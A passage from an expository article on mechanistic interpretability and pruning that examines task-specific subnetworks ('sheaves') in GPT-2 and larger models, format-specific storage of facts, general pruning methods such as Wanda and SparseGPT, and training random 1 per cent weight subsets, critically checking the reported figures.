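| Reflexive number, reflexive gender | 18.3% | 0.91% | 17,693 |
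| Regular noun, irregular noun | 21.1% | 4.72% | 69,364 |
| Regular noun, noun after adjective | 18.5% | 4.96% | 74,782 |
| Regular noun, irregular noun after adjective | 18.2% | 6.06% | 96,727 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that similar tasks have similar sheaves. They suggest that the two reflexive tasks have low weight overlap because edges guide the computation and weights store information. The tasks use similar sentences, but one requires knowing that Katherine is a woman and the other that Susan is one person.

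A comparison with chance supports part of this. At the densities in the main experiment, two random sets of weights the size of the two reflexive sheaves would share about 18,000 weights, almost exactly the reported number. Random sets the size of the regular and irregular noun sheaves would share about 400, far fewer than the reported 69,364. So the noun tasks seem to rely on some of the same weights, while the reflexive tasks apparently do not.

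The weight percentages are not fully reliable, however. Dividing the number of shared weights by the overlap gives the number of weights in at least one of the two sheaves. This is about 0.30 million for reflexive gender and regular nouns, 1.32 million for reflexive number and regular nouns, and 1.94 million for the two reflexive tasks. If each task's sheaf were the same in every pair, the third number could not exceed the sum of the first two, which is 1.62 million. Either the pairs come from different runs of the search or at least one figure is wrong.

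Edge overlap is a poor measure of how similar two tasks are. When reusing edges was not penalized, Chen and colleagues found that two edge-only sheaves for the same task overlapped by only 19 to 26 per cent, hardly more than Yu and colleagues found between different tasks. The six pairs in the table are also a small sample. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a more systematic test on neurons, which shuffles the tasks' domain labels 10,000 times to check whether tasks overlap more within a domain than across domains.

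A large overlap between the subnetworks for two tasks doesn't establish that the model uses the same method for both. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that in Gemma-3-12B, circuits for any two of its rating tasks share about half or more of their components, and interprets this as evidence of a common evaluator. But addition and science questions also share many components in Li and Subramani's experiments, and models probably don't solve both in the same way. Some of the shared components probably do general work that any prompt requires.

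### Where factual sheaves keep their parts

Sheaves can also suggest where in the model a computation happens. In the PARAREL sheaves, Yu and colleagues found that MLPs keep substantially more weights than attention heads, especially in the lower layers. In the upper layers, edges from MLPs to attention heads outnumber edges from heads to MLPs. This fits an existing two-stage account of factual recall, in which early MLPs retrieve facts about the subject and later heads pass on the relevant one.

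Part of this pattern follows from the structure of GPT-2 small. Each MLP has twice as many weights as the attention heads in its layer, so keeping the same share of both would leave twice as many MLP weights. The number of possible edges also differs by direction. In the last layer, 12 heads with three inputs each can read from 11 earlier MLPs, which makes 396 possible edges, while the MLP can read from 144 heads. Random pruning would therefore leave almost three times as many edges from MLPs to heads in that layer as from heads to the MLP.

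Yu and colleagues report the number of edges, not the share of possible edges, so it is hard to tell how much of the edge pattern is specific to factual recall. The concentration of MLP weights in the lower layers is better evidence, because the MLPs in all layers are the same size.

### One fact, different questions

The PARAREL sheaves cover facts only as sentence completions. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, asked whether a model uses the same parts to answer a question about the same fact in another format, such as multiple choice. A database can store the fact that Paris is the capital of France once and use that record for every query. If a language model did the same, a fact learned in one format should be available in every other format the model can handle.

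Elhelo and colleagues tested this on saved copies of OLMo-3-7B, an open model, from 105 points in its training. Let E(f, t) be the first point at which the model reliably gives fact f in format t, E(f, other) the first at which it gives f in any other format, and E(t) the first at which it gives at least a quarter of all the facts in format t. With a single store, one would expect

E(f, t) ≤ max( E(f, other), E(t) )

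If a model can answer an open question about France's capital from point 40 and can handle multiple choice from point 60, it should choose Paris in a multiple-choice question by point 60. Predictions of this kind failed for 47.9 per cent of 1,031 pairs of fact and format, and for 50.3 per cent of pairs in a model with 32 billion weights.

They then trained masks over attention heads and MLP neurons in four models with 7 to 27 billion weights, one mask for each pair of fact and format. They trained each mask to select a small set of heads and neurons that meets three conditions. Setting the selected parts to zero must stop the model from giving the fact in that format. When placeholders replace the subject's name, putting back the values these parts had on the normal prompt must restore the answer. Neither intervention may affect the same fact in other formats or other facts in the same format.

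The search found such sets. In OLMo-2-7B, zeroing a set found for countries' official languages reduced accuracy on its target by 29 to 89 per cent, depending on the format, and by at most 8 per cent elsewhere. Restoring a set's values recovered 69 to 102 per cent of the accuracy lost when placeholders replaced the country's name.

These results are evidence against the idea that a model stores each fact in one place and uses it for every question. They also suggest that editing a fact in one format may leave it intact in others. When a model reasons step by step, it seems to use parts for several formats. In Gemma-2-9B, removing the parts for one format cut accuracy on the countries of landmarks by 20 to 72 per cent when the model answered directly, but by 12 to 30 per cent when it reasoned first. Removing the most damaging parts for another format cut accuracy by at most 8 per cent for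 direct answers, but by 11 to 31 per cent with reasoning.

However, the masks don't rule out a shared store. The search penalises any set whose removal harms other formats, so it would avoid a shared store even if one existed. Restoring values doesn't rule one out either, because those values come from a run of the full model. For example, if a shared store retrieves "Paris" and a few neurons pass it on only in multiple-choice questions, the values of those neurons already contain the answer. The neurons could then meet all three conditions without storing the fact.

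The training results are also partly compatible with a single store. Picking an answer from four options takes less knowledge than producing it, so a model with a single, gradually strengthening memory would be able to pick the answer before it could produce it. This fits the finding that only 3 to 42 per cent of facts learned in formats with a choice of answers appeared on time in other formats (excluding true-or-false questions). But facts that the model could already produce appeared on time in only 40 to 90 per cent of cases, which a single gradual memory explains less easily.

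### From one task to many

DiscoGP finds a sheaf with a loss that rewards the right answer to one kind of prompt, so little in the search preserves the model's other abilities or the probabilities it gives to other words. A sheaf also leaves out interactions between tasks. For example, the sheaf for reflexive number does not show that the parts for irregular nouns can reduce its accuracy by 20 points.

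General pruning, which tries to keep as many abilities as possible, has to stop much earlier. A widely used method, Wanda, removes the weights with the smallest product of absolute value and typical input. According to *AutoAssumption* (2026), the full LLaMA-7B averages 60.4 per cent on seven zero-shot benchmarks of reading, common sense and science, and about 55 per cent after Wanda removes half its weights. In *Looking Inside LLMs*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) removed 70 per cent of the weights from Llama-3-8B and tested it on the same benchmarks. With Wanda, it averaged between 27 and 38 per cent, depending on how they distributed the removals across layers. With SparseGPT, which also adjusts the remaining weights, it averaged 37 to 43 per cent. Guessing would average about 36 per cent, since three of the benchmarks have two options per question and the other four have four options.

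Averages can also hide uneven losses across tasks. When Huang and colleagues used SparseGPT to remove half the weights of Qwen3-8B, the share of answers with the wrong grid size rose from 12 to 61 per cent on puzzles that require copying a shape, but only from 83 to 89 per cent on puzzles that require scaling one.

The contrast with sheaves, which do one task with less than 5 per cent of the weights, is partly due to the method. DiscoGP trains its mask on the task itself, while Wanda and SparseGPT use quick calculations on general text. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) prunes further, using more computation, by removing weights from LLaMA-2-7B gradually while continuing to train it on 524 million tokens. The pruned model averaged 52 per cent on seven zero-shot tasks with 70 per cent of its weights removed, and 42 per cent with 90 per cent removed. Performance on maths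 problems and open questions still got worse, especially at the highest pruning rates. This training also changes the remaining weights, so the result is no longer a subnetwork of the original model.

The experiments with sheaves show that each of 19 tasks has a small subnetwork of its own. They don't show that one small subnetwork can do all 19, let alone everything else the model does. The average factual sheaf keeps 2.77 per cent of the weights. If the sheaves overlapped only by chance, n of them would together cover a share of

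1 − (1 − 0.0277)ⁿ

If the sheaves overlapped only by chance, those for the 12 relations would together cover 29 per cent of the weights, and sheaves for 100 relations would cover 94 per cent. If all the sheaves shared half their weights, 100 of them would still cover about three quarters of the model's weights, and they would still miss many facts that were not in their training prompts.

Combining many sheaves would also increase interference. If n sheaves use different weights and inputs in the same node, merging them creates n(n − 1) terms that pair one sheaf's weights with another's input, or 2 terms for two sheaves and 9,900 for a hundred.

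Choosing a mask also specifies the task in advance. A sheaf for capitals receives only questions about capitals, so it doesn't need the parts that distinguish them from questions about record labels. A model for general use has to infer what the user wants from the prompt. Zero-shot ability in general depends on this step, which experiments on one task at a time leave out.

Subnetworks for broader behaviour can be almost identical. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks*, pruned Llama-2-13B to produce different personality types. The masks for introverts and extroverts differed by only about 1.3 per cent, so this small difference is what distinguishes the two personalities.

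### Training a random 1 per cent

Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026), in *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, report that many random 1 per cent subsets of a model's weights are enough for further training. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights on maths problems and alphabetical sorting, using reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. They drew 20 random subsets and trained only one subset at a time. Nearly all the models did at least as well as one whose weights had all been trained, although any two subsets overlapped by only about 0.005, as expected by chance. Performance stayed close to that of full training down to about 0.05 per cent of the weights and collapsed below about 0.01 per cent.

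The other 99 per cent of the weights keep their trained values and still take part in the computation, so this result does not show that a random 1 per cent of a model can do the task alone. If θ is the trained weights, m the mask and Δ the change made by further training, Adewuyi and colleagues run θ + m·Δ, whereas a weight mask on its own leaves m·θ.

Suppose a model has two weights, a = 3 and b = 5, and outputs their sum, but the desired output is 9. Training can succeed by adding 1 to either weight. But if the other weight is then set to zero, the output is only 4 or 6, so neither updated weight can do the task alone.

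Adewuyi and colleagues attribute their result to the small number of independent directions in which this kind of training changes a model's behaviour. They estimate about 44 such directions for the sorting task in the smaller model. Under their assumptions, a large enough random subset of weights can approximate any change in those directions.

A random 1 per cent of the weights would almost certainly fail if all the others were set to zero. Jang and colleagues report that even when SparseGPT keeps a carefully chosen 5 per cent of LLaMA-2-7B's weights, without further training, perplexity rises from 5.5 to 5,619. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely candidates for the next token.
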